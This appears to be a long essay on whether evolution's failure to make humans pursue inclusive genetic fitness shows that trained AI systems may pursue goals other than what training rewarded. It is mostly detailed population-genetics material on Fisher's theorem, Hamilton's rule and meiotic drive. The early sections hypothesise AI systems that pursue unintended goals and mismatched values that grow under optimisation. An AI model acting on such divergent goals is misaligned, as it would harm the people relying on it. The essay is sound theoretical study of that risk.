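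TekhneMakre explains this with a program that searches for computer chip layouts with low latency, or short delays. The program optimises, since it finds one of the very few layouts that are exceptionally fast. But it does not plan, and it has no preferences about what happens once the chip is in use. Like evolution, it lacks what TekhneMakre calls an "agent-utility function", which ranks long-run futures and guides a planner's actions. Humans arguably have one, though a complicated one, because they hope for things such as a flourishing civilisation spread across galaxies.

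Cannell objected that evolution is an optimiser in a general sense, because it uses energy to push populations in a direction they would not take by chance, and that this direction is its utility function. Engineers who simulate evolution write a fitness function into the program, and Cannell argued that in nature physics does the equivalent calculation. Cannell also proposed measuring the result by compression. A model that could predict the fitness of any genome would make it possible to greatly compress a record of all the DNA that has ever existed, which would be impossible if the sequences were random.

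Cannell and TekhneMakre use one term for both a direction and a ranking of outcomes. A direction is enough to explain how eyes and brains came about, and Cannell's compressed record would be good evidence of one. But a direction does not rank outcomes far from anything the process has encountered, such as a world of people with XNA, and those are the outcomes on which people want an AI to share their view.

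TekhneMakre therefore distinguishes selection-misalignment from *values-misalignment*. An agent is values-misaligned with the agent that made it if it pursues a goal at the expense of its maker's goals. Evolution has no goals, so humans cannot be values-misaligned with it. TekhneMakre holds that humans are still selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage, which requires only that that evolution selected for one thing and humans pursue another.

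An AI could be misaligned in one of these ways and not the other. TekhneMakre imagines training an AI to imitate people, and expects that once it became exceptionally good at this, it would pursue something other than imitation. If it pursued human welfare, it would be selection-misaligned, but its makers would be delighted. If it pursued only perfect imitation, it would match its selection criterion exactly but might ruin everything its makers cared about. Selection-misalignment is therefore not dangerous in itself. Anyone warning about AI also needs a reason to think that whatever the AI ends up pursuing will be bad for people. Evolution had no values, so it cannot be an example of a maker whose creation thwarted its values.

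### Two claims about learners and rewards

Without any goal for evolution, what remains of the argument comes down to two claims:

1. If a learning process rewards X, the system it produces need not desire X.
2. This is true even if the system fully understands what X is, and knows that a process rewarding X produced it.

Squirrels are enough to illustrate the first claim, since they have no concept of fitness to desire. Humans are the natural example for the second, more interesting claim. Biologists understand fitness very well, and mostly do not make it their goal. This counts against the reply that the mouse in the maze was just too simple to know that the researchers were rewarding it for reaching cheese, and that a cleverer system would have understood and gone along with them.

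A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that optimising a complicated system until it scores well doesn't reveal how it gets its score. Nobody can therefore be confident about what it will do in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. The commenter regards evolution as one piece of evidence for this general claim. The post accepts only what it calls the weakest possible conclusion, which is that a process selecting things by some criterion can produce something with other goals.

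Both claims are only that the system *need not* desire X, so one clear case of a system that does not desire X would prove them, and a few people who do desire X would not refute them. Cannell mentions men who make great efforts to donate sperm for little or no pay, some of whom have committed serious crimes to do so. TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific donors probably count as pursuing IGF, along with some women who choose to have a dozen children. If so, a process can sometimes produce an agent that pursues what it was selected for, even if it does not do so reliably.

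### How often, how far and how badly

Showing that something can happen does not show how often it happens. Suppose human evolution is one random draw from all the processes that could produce an agent able to understand its own origins, and let q be the probability that such an agent pursues something other than what the process selected for. If every value of q seemed equally likely beforehand, then after one observed mismatch the middle 95 per cent of the probability covers values from about 0.16 to 0.99, which excludes very little. The billions of people alive today are not separate draws, because they inherited their motives from a largely shared history.

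Human evolution may not even be the right kind of case to compare with AI training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection acts on genomes, which only guide the growth of brains, while AI training directly adjusts the counterpart of the brain. It argues that no genome could reliably make every adult want a highly abstract goal, whatever their upbringing. If so, selection would have failed to make people want IGF no matter how easy it is to give an AI a goal by adjusting its weights, and the failure is hardly evidence about AI. It would be more like evidence about trying to give an AI its goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do. TurnTrout similarly argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that selection can't act directly on high-level features of thought.

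Both claims about learners still hold under this objection, since they do not depend on why the mismatch arose, but the objection reduces what anyone can predict from them. The post compares relying on evolution today to estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the average of earlier wars. Relying on evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained AI systems behave in new conditions, and the post argues that even poor evidence of this kind is much more relevant.

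We can measure how far people have departed from X only if X has a scale. A commenter on the post uses the number of babies and judges that humans do far better than chance and far worse than they could, but thinks that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. For people with XNA, the result would depend on the scale chosen, because they would have departed completely from copying DNA but hardly at all from copying genetic information.

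Soares and TurnTrout differ on how much harm a mismatch between an AI's ends and human values would do. Soares argues that optimisation tends to push things to extremes, where concepts that usually go together differ widely, so any mismatch is likely to grow once the AI gains new options. TurnTrout suspects that this argument proves too much. It would imply that a copy of TurnTrout that differs only in also valuing coffee, at $40 a month, would become badly misaligned with the original as soon as one of them started optimising in earnest, which is hard to believe. Some differences in values let both parties get much of what they want and others do not, and the human case does not show which kind to expect between people and an AI.

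### Whether "selected for X" still needs an X

Talking about selection instead of goals does not remove the original difficulty, because "selected for X" still leaves X to be specified. But we may not need to specify it if people fail to pursue X on any reasonable choice of it. Soares asks how people would like to be killed and replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about IGF would find this close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it abhorrent. They would presumably like it no better if the replacement spread their genetic information in some other format, or devoted itself to making things that last and multiply. So we can say, without deciding which of these targets selection favoured, that people do not single-mindedly pursue it.

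But this does not work for every X. Sotala's view that selection favoured particular traits suggests an X made up of inherited desires, such as a liking for sweetness, care for children and a wish for respect. Humans do pursue that X, so by this description they are not selection-misaligned, and the description fits the record because those desires did spread. The argument for a target closer to leaving copies is that, as in the moth example, it helps to predict what will spread in an unfamiliar environment. Anyone who uses humans to illustrate the two claims about learners and rewards needs a reason of this sort for describing selection in terms of copies rather than desires, but does not need to decide whether the copies must be made of DNA.

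## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Yudkowsky writes that selection optimised hominids for inclusive genetic fitness. "Optimised" could mean at least three things here: that selection raises the average fitness of a population, that it produces organisms that act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, or that there is some quantity that always rises when selection acts. People often switch between these claims, but one can be true of a population when the others are not.

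Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximises anything, largely according to their field. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes textbooks on ecology and animal behaviour that take fitness maximisation for granted, but notes that most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this assumption.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

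The best-known argument that selection raises average fitness comes from R. A. Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and population genetics. In 1930 Fisher published a "fundamental theorem of natural selection", according to which fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It can't be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that fitness never falls. In a population with separate generations, one also has to divide by the average:

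change in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

This is the simple Price equation with fitness as the trait, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. In the earlier population of two equally common types with fitnesses 3 and 4, the variance is 0.25 and the average is 3.5, so average fitness should rise by 0.25 ÷ 3.5 = 0.071, to 3.571. A direct count gives the same average, since the next generation has 300 of the first type and 400 of the second, and (300 × 3 + 400 × 4) ÷ 700 = 3.571.

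Fisher's own version does not divide by mean fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that it is therefore wrong for fitness in the ordinary sense of offspring per generation, but right for the growth rate in continuous time, which is what Fisher had in mind.

If nothing else changes, average fitness in the example rises until everyone belongs to the second type and the average is 4. The variance is then zero, so the rise stops. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the general result that, without mutation and with constant fitnesses, average fitness rises to that of the fittest type present at the start. Constant fitness is a restrictive condition, since fitness usually depends on crowding, disease and rivals.

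Suppose the same habitat has room for only 200 adults, and crowding kills the surplus young of both types in equal proportion. Each adult then leaves one surviving offspring on average, with the first type averaging 0.857 and the second 1.143. The variance in fitness is 0.0204, so the theorem gives a rise of the same size. But average fitness in the next generation is still 1, because everyone now faces more of the better competitors. This worsening of the environment lowers average fitness by exactly as much as selection raises it. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) works through simulations in which the two effects cancel in every generation.

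In 1972 Price proposed that Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to natural selection. This part is the change that would occur if the alleles' shares changed but each allele's effect stayed at its present value. Fisher counted any change in the effects themselves as a change in the environment. Many readers had thought the theorem described the total change in average fitness, which would make it false, because average fitness can fall. Fisher knew this and had constructed an example.

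For sexually reproducing organisms, the theorem uses only the part of the genetic variance in fitness that alleles' average effects account for, called the additive genetic variance. Fisher defined an allele's average effect as, roughly, how much fitness would change on average if a random individual had one more copy of the allele. The rest of the genetic variance comes from particular combinations of alleles, which parents do not pass on intact.

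### Sickle-cell inheritance

The standard example of this difficulty is the sickle-cell allele. People with one copy, called carriers, have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that in a malarial region fitness is 0.9 for people with no copies, 1 for carriers, and 0.2 for people with two copies. Carriers are the fittest, but they cannot take over the population, because only half the children of two carriers are carriers.

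| Genotype | Fitness | Share if all parents are carriers | Share once the population settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal alleles | 0.9 | 25% | 79.0% |
| One of each (carrier) | 1 | 50% | 19.8% |
| Two sickle alleles | 0.2 | 25% | 1.2% |
| Average fitness | | 0.775 | 0.911 |

The allele frequencies stop changing when the sickle allele makes up 11 per cent of the copies of the gene. At that point a sickle allele is paired with a normal allele 89 per cent of the time and with another sickle allele 11 per cent of the time, so its average fitness is 0.889 × 1 + 0.111 × 0.2 = 0.911. A normal allele has an average fitness of 0.889 × 0.9 + 0.111 × 1, which is also 0.911, so neither becomes more common. If the sickle allele becomes rarer, it is paired with another sickle allele less often, so its average fitness rises and its frequency increases again.

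No other mixture of these two alleles would give a randomly mating population a higher average fitness than 0.911. So selection maximises average fitness here, within the limits that inheritance sets. But four people in five are not carriers, so most individuals don't have the fittest available genotype.

The case also shows why Fisher needed to separate selection from other causes of change in average fitness. If every parent is a carrier, they all have a fitness of 1, so selection has no variance to act on and each allele's share stays at 50 per cent. Yet average fitness falls from 1 to 0.775 in a single generation, because reproduction breaks up the carriers' combination of alleles.

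Average fitness reliably increases when there is one gene, mating is random and differences in survival are constant, but it may not when two or more genes interact. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which it falls and the population settles far from any peak in average fitness. As Birch explains, this can happen because a gene that helps a parent may harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes.

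### When rivals change the environment

Average fitness can also fall with the simplest inheritance if an animal's fitness depends on what others do, as happened with gene A. Grafen tests Fisher's theorem on a standard model of this kind, the hawk–dove game, in which animals meet in pairs to contest a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. Suppose each animal leaves 5 offspring apart from the contest, getting the whole resource adds 2.5, and losing a fight subtracts 5. Two doves then gain 1.25 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 2.5 and the dove gains nothing. Two hawks lose 1.25 each on average.

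In a model population made up only of doves, each dove leaves 6.25 offspring, but a rare hawk leaves 7.5. Hawks therefore spread until they make up half the population. Hawks and doves then leave 5.625 offspring each, so selection has lowered average fitness by a tenth. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), selection in models of this type is guaranteed to raise average fitness only if the payoffs are symmetric, meaning that each type gains as much from meeting the other as the other gains from meeting it. The payoffs for hawks and doves are not symmetric, but those in sickle-cell inheritance are, because it makes no difference which of a person's two alleles is the sickle one.

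Fisher's theorem still holds for hawks and doves. While hawks are spreading, they leave more offspring than doves, so the part of the change in average fitness that Fisher attributed to selection is positive. He counted the harm that the extra hawks do to everyone as a worsening of the environment. Birch objects that selection made the hawks more common, so the harm is an effect of selection too. With gene A, when half the population carries the gene, Fisher's part of the change is a rise of 0.0006, but average fitness falls by 0.0044.

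Grafen defends Fisher's measure by arguing that selection works without foresight. Selection sorts organisms by how they do in present conditions, so a measure of it should ignore what the sorting leads to later. This is a good reason to use Fisher's measure when explaining how adaptations arise, because the traits that make a hawk good at fighting accumulate whether or not the population is doing well. But the measure can't support the claim that selection makes populations fitter, because it leaves out harm that selection itself has caused.

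No quantity that depends only on a population's make-up can increase in every case, because populations can return to an earlier state. In Sotala's cycle of toxin-making bacteria, for example, the population may end up exactly as it began, so any such quantity must have returned to its old value and can't have risen at every step. Fisher's measure avoids this problem only because it is a rate of change, not a level. Selection makes a positive contribution in each generation, but these contributions need not accumulate, and in the crowded habitat average fitness stays at 1 forever.

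Researchers are still looking for such quantities under narrower conditions. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic under weak selection* (2025) concerns a possible replacement for average fitness, which can fall when fitness depends on how common each type is. The replacement is meant to be a quantity that does not decrease on average when selection is weak.

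### Grafen's optimisation programme

Organisms can act as if they were maximising something even when average fitness falls. Once half the population are hawks, all the animals would do better if they were all doves, but none could leave more offspring by switching strategy on its own. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and many biologists who describe animals as maximisers have something like it in mind.

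*Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen 2006) is the most ambitious attempt to justify that description. Grafen borrows a tool from economics called an optimisation programme, which consists of a set of strategies an individual could follow and a quantity, the maximand, that depends on the strategy. A solution is a strategy in the set that makes the maximand as large as possible. An organism acts as if maximising its inclusive fitness when its behaviour solves a programme in which inclusive fitness is the maximand.

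In Grafen's example, an animal can eat or hide. Hiding gives a payoff of 0.9. Eating gives 1.05 if a predator is far away, but if the predator is near, the animal has a 20 per cent chance of dying, which cuts the average payoff to 0.84. The predator can't be seen, but it can make the reeds rustle. Suppose the predator is near half the time and the rustling is loud half the time, with the predator near in 90 per cent of the loud cases and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. A deaf animal should always eat, for an average payoff of 0.945. An animal that can hear should hide when the rustling is loud, because eating would then give only 0.861, and eat when it is quiet, for a payoff of 1.029. This rule gives an average of 0.965. An animal that follows it acts as if it had worked out the probabilities, but it needs only a tendency to hide from loud noises.

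Grafen then proves four links between such programmes and changes in the shares of genes:

1. If every individual follows a best strategy, selection is not expected to change any gene's share, and no other available strategy would spread if it appeared.
2. If all individuals do equally badly, selection again changes nothing, but some better strategy would spread if it appeared.
3. If some individuals do better than others, each gene's share changes, on average, in line with its covariance with the maximand.
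4. If selection has no differences to act on and no available strategy would spread, every individual is following a best strategy.

The second link applies, for example, to a population of animals that always eat, whatever they hear. Selection has no differences to act on, but a mutant that hides when the reeds rustle loudly would spread. While both kinds are present, the third link applies and genes for hiding at the right time become more common. The fourth link is the most striking because it starts from facts about genes and ends with what looks like rational choice.

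The proof needs strong assumptions. The effects of different animals' actions on an individual's offspring must simply add up, and each effect must depend only on the animal that acts. A strategy's success must not depend on how common it is, which excludes the hawk-dove game. All individuals must face the same problems, averaged over the situations they may meet. The proof also covers only one set of genes at a time, all with the same pattern of inheritance.

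Grafen himself gives a case where a simple sum over offspring gives the wrong answer. In some species of bees and wasps, sisters start a nest together, and full sisters have a relatedness of three quarters. Suppose a female could give up her own two daughters to raise her sister's daughters from two to four. Counting daughters, she loses 2 and gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so she should not help. But suppose four daughters together have a 60 per cent chance of starting a nest and two have only a 10 per cent chance. Counting nests, she loses 0.1 and gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so she should help. The two counts disagree because a third and fourth daughter add more to the chance of a nest than a first and second. Most biologists would see that they should count nests here, but Grafen's general method doesn't include that step.

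### What the links leave out

Birch accepts the four links as mathematics but argues that they do not show that selection leads to maximising organisms. Showing that would require a link between the best strategies and population equilibria. Grafen instead links the best strategies to conditions in which fitness does not differ between individuals and no available strategy would spread.

Sickle-cell inheritance shows that equilibrium and Grafen's condition for optimality can each occur without the other. A population with 11 per cent sickle alleles is at equilibrium, yet its members differ greatly in fitness and most of them lack the fittest genotype. A population made up entirely of carriers meets Grafen's condition because everyone has the fittest genotype, but it is not at equilibrium, since some of the next generation will not be carriers. Grafen has discussed such cases and later conceded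 that they may call the value of the links into question.

Birch also objects that the third link doesn't show that selection leads populations to a best strategy. According to the link, genes associated with higher inclusive fitness spread at each step, but this is equally true of populations that keep cycling through the same states. The proof therefore doesn't show how often real populations settle on a best strategy.

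One reply is that genetic obstacles are temporary. The theorist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before its terminus. The 11 per cent mixture would be one stop. A mutation that protected all its carriers against malaria without causing anaemia would set the population moving again, and selection would eventually reach a point where no such improvement remained. This is plausible, but it requires the right mutations to occur and the environment to stay the same for long enough, neither of which is guaranteed. The reply also cannot be used to defend Grafen's proof, which assumes there are no mutations.

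Birch accepts that fitness maximisation can happen. Some traits come close to the best available design, so the special conditions that allow it must sometimes have held. Birch recommends working out what those conditions are and then checking whether they held for a given trait. To conclude that a human trait such as a taste for music or a fear of strangers maximised our ancestors' inclusive fitness, we would therefore need evidence about that particular trait, not just a general theorem.

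### Weak selection

Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, come closer to a general answer by considering only populations that no available mutant can invade. They ask what the members of such populations appear to be maximising, and they allow an individual's success to depend on what others do. In their view, Grafen's proof does not allow for this in any broad sense.

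They find that at such a point a version of inclusive fitness is always at a maximum. But it belongs to an allele, averaged over all its carriers of a given kind, such as workers or queens. One animal generally cannot maximise it, because part of it depends on what the allele occurs alongside, which is the result of births and deaths in earlier generations.

Suppose animals live in small groups that few of them leave. An allele that greatly improves its carriers' survival will tend to fill groups with other carriers, so the relatedness between neighbours depends on what the allele does. An animal can't produce the same result by changing its own behaviour today. Some alleles spread entirely because of the genes they are inherited with. For example, an allele that changes how often chromosomes exchange pieces may not improve its carrier's survival, but become common because it ends up alongside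 successful genes more often.

This problem disappears if selection is weak. An allele with a very small effect hardly changes who lives next to whom, so one can treat relatedness as fixed. Lehmann and Rousset prove that each individual then appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness, if the others are doing the same. They defend the approximation by noting that engineers landed people on the Moon using Newton's mechanics, which is also an approximation.

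That defence is reasonable for traits that evolved in many small steps, as complex organs mostly did. It is weaker for an allele with a drastic effect, like the sickle-cell one. The result also requires a population close to the point where no mutant can invade, and it is hard to tell how close real populations are. At that point, the inclusive-fitness gain from helping slightly more, rb − c, should be about zero. A review of field studies by the biologist Andrew Bourke found only a weak tendency for it to be positive, which Lehmann and Rousset read as a sign that populations are near equilibrium. Noisy measurements could produce a similar pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

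### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

A more heated argument concerns Hamilton's rule itself, the condition rb > c from which inclusive fitness comes. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked the theory in *Nature*, claiming that the rule "almost never holds". Wilson had once been among the theory's best-known supporters. The following year 137 researchers signed a reply that accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Another group of defenders wrote that it was "simply incorrect" to say that the rule needs restrictive assumptions.

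Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, argue that both sides were right because they were using one name for two different rules. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson meant what Birch and Okasha call the special form, in which b and c are the fixed payoffs of an act and the rule is exact only if payoffs are additive. The defenders meant the general form, in which b and c are statistical averages across the whole population and the rule is always true. Theorists most often use a third, approximate form, which neither side meant. It applies to very small differences in behaviour and allows non-additive payoffs, but it requires weak selection.

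An example shows how the three forms differ. Suppose asexual animals interact in pairs with a relatedness of one half. A helper gives up 1 offspring and its partner gains 1.5, but when two helpers meet, each gains 1 more. Helping spreads, although by the special form it should die out, because rb is 0.75 and c is 1. When half the population are helpers, a helper has another helper as its partner three quarters of the time, and a non-helper has one a quarter of the time. On average, a helper then has 0.875 more offspring than an animal with no interactions, while a non-helper has only 0.375 more.

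The general form uses the values of b and c that best fit everyone's fitness. When half the population help, these are 2 and 0.5, so rb is 1, which is greater than c, and the rule gives the right answer. But the values depend on how common helping is as well as on the act itself. When helpers are very rare, the best-fitting values are about 1.83 and 0.67.

To see how the approximate form works, suppose each animal can help to any degree between 0 and 1, and the bonus is the product of the two partners' degrees. If nobody helps yet, a mutant that helps to a degree of 0.01 gives up 0.01 offspring and gains back 0.0075 on average through partners that carry the same allele. The bonus is at most 0.0001, too small to make up the difference, so slight helpfulness dies out, as the approximate form predicts. Full helpfulness would spread, but the approximate form can't be relied on to predict the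 fate of a mutation that large.

Nowak and colleagues replied to their critics that the general form of the rule has "no explanatory power for theory or experiment", because its costs and benefits depend on the whole system. They have a point about prediction. As Birch and Okasha note, a behaviour can satisfy the general rule when it is rare and fail it when it is common, and in some models raising relatedness makes cooperation less likely to evolve. Defenders answer that the rule shows what many different models have in common. They can also point out that the theory's basic prediction, that organisms tend to direct costly help towards relatives, has held up in microbes, insects and vertebrates.

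Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that the rule has many versions, each with more terms than the last and all true in every population. Being always true is therefore no reason to prefer the version with only b and c. Van Veelen proposes choosing the version whose terms match how fitness works in the species. The test of a good choice is that the fitted values stay the same as the population changes. In the example of the helpers, adding a third term for the bonus gives a cost of 1, a benefit of 1.5 and a bonus of 1 whether helpers are rare or common. In the commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) sees the paper as a sign that a framework for such cases is taking shape.

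This is a sensible way to settle the argument over the rule, but it does little to support the claim that organisms maximise inclusive fitness, because a rule for when an allele spreads can always hold even if there is no quantity that individuals always maximise. Birch and Okasha explain why putting the general form's b and c into the maximand would not make Grafen's result fully general. An organism's inclusive fitness is supposed to depend on what the organism does, but these values change with the make-up of the population.

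### How far inclusive fitness is special

Biologists can also work out which alleles spread without using inclusive fitness. They count the offspring an animal actually has, including those it owes to help from others, and check whether carriers of an allele have more than non-carriers. This method generally gives the same answer as inclusive fitness, and many theorists now find it easier.

Inclusive fitness is distinctive because it counts only what the organism itself brings about, and not, for example, the benefit of having had helpful neighbours. We can therefore ask what a worker ant could do to raise its inclusive fitness, and the answer often predicts well what worker ants do. Counting only the ant's own offspring would make its behaviour look pointless, and the good of the species would poorly predict the behaviour of hawks, or of mothers who have as many sons as daughters. This is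 a reason to single out inclusive fitness when describing how organisms are built, whether one wants humans to look like a success or a failure.

This privilege holds only approximately, and only for traits that weak selection shaped in fairly stable conditions without serious genetic obstacles. A defensible version of the first premise of the argument about AI is that selection tended to build organisms that behaved as if maximising inclusive fitness. The mathematics does not support Yudkowsky's stronger statement that selection optimised hominids for this "and nothing else".

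Even the defensible version does not give evolution a goal. A planner who wanted people in malarial regions to have high inclusive fitness would look for a better gene rather than accept a mixture that leaves 1.2 per cent of them with a crippling disease. Under selection, the mixture persists until a better gene happens to arise. A planner who wanted hawks and doves to have many offspring would try to stop the hawks fighting, whereas selection made hawks more common.

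It also doesn't follow that organisms have inclusive fitness as a goal. Grafen's theorem, like Lehmann and Rousset's, is about what organisms do in the conditions under which selection shaped them, not what they want. Early humans could have behaved almost ideally for their inclusive fitness without ever wanting it. If so, their descendants never gave it up as an aim; the same wants began to have different results when conditions changed.

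## Selection among genes and cells inside one body

Describing an organism as maximising its inclusive fitness assumes that its parts work towards one end, which they sometimes don't. A gene can spread while reducing the number of offspring its carriers have, and a cell can multiply until it kills the body it belongs to. People are therefore right to object that selection acts on genes and cells as well as organisms, but this objection can mean several things, and only some of them count against naming inclusive genetic fitness as the target.

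### What "the level of selection" can mean

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates four questions, each about a different role in selection. In a herd where faster deer escape predators more often and have faster young, the genes are the *replicators*, which pass on their structure by being copied. The deer are the *interactors*, which meet the environment as wholes and so determine which replicators spread, since a predator catches a whole deer. If selection has built up the deer's speed over many generations, the deer are also the *manifestors of adaptation*. The *beneficiary* is whatever gains in the long run. The biologist Richard Dawkins gives this role to the replicators, because genes start the causal chain that produces a fast deer.

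Two people may therefore agree about everything that happens in the herd even if one says that selection acts on genes and the other says that it acts on deer. The positions on evolution's target also answer different questions. Yudkowsky's claim about a gene's share is about replicators, whereas inclusive fitness is a property of the organisms that carry the adaptations. Sotala's moths, which birds eat or overlook depending on their colour, are interactors. Cannell's score for the human species is closest to a claim about the beneficiary. Lloyd writes that she has found no author who gives species or lineages that role, so Cannell may be a rare case.

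Lloyd also distinguishes two senses of "adaptation". In peppered moths, selection only changed the proportions of pale and dark forms that already existed. In Darwin's finches, many accumulated changes produced beaks unlike any in the ancestral population. Human brains are adaptations in this second sense. The argument about AI therefore depends both on whether selection occurs among genes or cells and on how much of the human brain such selection built.

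In *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, Krupp (2024) argues that each trait has a proper level of selection, which depends on what caused the trait to spread. Krupp illustrates this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a toy that holds large white marbles and small grey ones. The toy has a divider with holes that only the small marbles fit through. Turning the toy sorts the marbles by both colour and size, but only their size causes the sorting. Similarly, a gene that selection favours becomes more common, whether it helps its carriers survive or disables rival sperm. Biologists can't tell which happened from the increase alone, but they can find out by studying what the gene does.

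### Meiotic drive in mice

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two alleles an equal chance of reaching an offspring. A *meiotic driver* is a piece of DNA that reaches more than half of the offspring. The best-known example in mammals is the t-haplotype, a block of linked genes that takes up a third of one chromosome in some house mice.

*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes how the t-haplotype works. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. But its genes act as a poison that makes sperm without it swim poorly, and as an antidote for sperm that carry it, so up to 90 per cent of the male's offspring inherit it. Females pass it to half of theirs. Reversed segments of the chromosome keep the poison and antidote together. Most versions also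 carry a defect that kills any embryo with two copies. In Lloyd's terms, the t-haplotype is more than a replicator, because sperm that carry it compete with other sperm inside one male, and the poison and antidote are adaptations for that contest.

How common should it become? The standard model assumes random mating in a very large population. Let x be the share of adults that carry one copy, and let m be the share of a carrier male's working sperm that contain it. Then, in the next generation:

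- The t-haplotype is in a share mx of the sperm that fertilise eggs, and in x/2 of the eggs.
- A share mx × x/2 = mx²/2 of embryos get two copies and die.
- A share mx(1 − x/2) + (1 − mx)x/2 = mx + x/2 − mx² get one copy.

Dividing the embryos with one copy by all the survivors gives the new share of carriers:

next x = (mx + x/2 − mx²) ÷ (1 − mx²/2)

While carriers are rare, the squared terms are negligible and the share of carriers grows by a factor of m + ½ in each generation, or 1.4 if m is 0.9. It stops growing when the next x equals the present one. Setting them equal and simplifying gives x² − 2x + 2 − 1/m = 0, so

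x = 1 − √((1 − m)/m)

If meiosis is fair, m is ½ and x is 0, so the t-haplotype disappears. If m is 0.9, the square root is one third, so two thirds of adults are carriers and one fifth of embryos die (0.9 × (2/3)² ÷ 2).

At this equilibrium, the two kinds of selection cancel. The t-haplotype makes up 33 per cent of the copies of this stretch of chromosome in the parents. Drive raises that to 47 per cent among the embryos, and the deaths bring it back to 33 per cent among the survivors. The rise from drive appears in the transmission term of the Price equation when the equation is applied to whole mice, and in the selection term when it is applied to sperm.

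The model also implies that a pair of carriers should lose 45 per cent of their embryos. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a similar loss, with litters falling from about seven pups to four when both parents were carriers.

But the t-haplotype is much rarer in the wild than the model predicts. Manser and colleagues cite surveys in which it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of copies, so 10 to 30 per cent of mice are carriers. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0 to about 30 per cent of mice. Researchers have proposed many explanations, including inbreeding, small isolated groups and females' avoidance of carriers.

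Manser and colleagues followed mice in a barn near Zurich for five and a half years and tested 2,177 pups. The t-haplotype's share of copies fell from 24 per cent among the first 50 adults to about 4.5 per cent, even though female carriers lived longer than other females. They think it fell because females often mate with more than one male. About 30 per cent of the barn's litters had more than one father. A carrier male disables nearly half of his sperm, which hardly matters if he is a female's only mate but puts him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's.

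In the model, the carriers' lower sperm count reduces their share of the population by only about 20 per cent, even if every female mates twice. For the explanation to work, their remaining sperm must also be worse at fertilising eggs, and the evidence for that is thin. In a laboratory test, carriers fathered 19 per cent of the pups in litters they shared with normal males, compared with the 28 per cent predicted from sperm numbers alone. But there were only four such litters, and the margin of error includes 28 per cent. The explanation is plausible and fits the decline in the barn well, but it depends on how much worse the carriers' sperm are at fertilising eggs, which has been poorly measured.

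Two versions of the first position can conflict. TekhneMakre's criterion is a gene's share of its population, while Yudkowsky's is inclusive fitness. These criteria agree about genes for helping kin but differ on the t-haplotype, which gains share while reducing its carriers' litter size.

### Transposable elements

Transposable elements can also spread at the organism's expense, by copying themselves around its genome. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize, but few biologists took much notice for about fifteen years. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) trace the wider interest in such DNA to two papers published back to back in *Nature* in 1980, by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza. Both pairs argued that DNA can spread without benefiting the organism.

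Sex makes this much easier. The mutants with ten times the normal amount of DNA became less common because they were asexual, so the extra DNA went only to their own offspring, which suffered all the harm it caused. In a sexual species, an element on one chromosome normally reaches half of a carrier's offspring. If it first copies itself to a different chromosome, three quarters of the offspring receive at least one copy. Suppose the element reduces its carriers' offspring by a quarter. A carrier that would have had two offspring then has 1.5 on average, of which 1.125 inherit the element. That is more than one per carrier, so the element spreads despite the harm. Real elements copy themselves far less often, so they can spread only if they do much less damage.

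These elements and their remains make up nearly half of the human genome, while the sequences that code for proteins make up less than 2 per cent. Most of the human copies are too damaged to move. Presgraves and colleagues note that some elements have acquired essential functions in their hosts, although most are parasites. Transposable elements have evolved mostly to get themselves copied, so we can infer little from their abundance about which kind of selection produced a complex organ. Judging selection's target by what fills the genome would favour these elements over the genes for eyes or brains.

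### Competition among cells

Cells in a body vary, divide at different rates and pass their mutations to the cells they produce, so selection can act on them too. Biologists call a mutation that helps a cell outgrow its neighbours a *driver mutation*. In normal skin, oesophagus and womb lining, often 30 to 50 per cent of cells carry one (Neville, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*). A cancer can develop when a cell lineage accumulates several driver mutations.

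Selection among the cells of a tumour favours those that grow and survive best, but *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* points out that a cancer seldom outlives its host. Any improvements the cells have acquired usually disappear with the host, so the next cancer must start again from normal cells.

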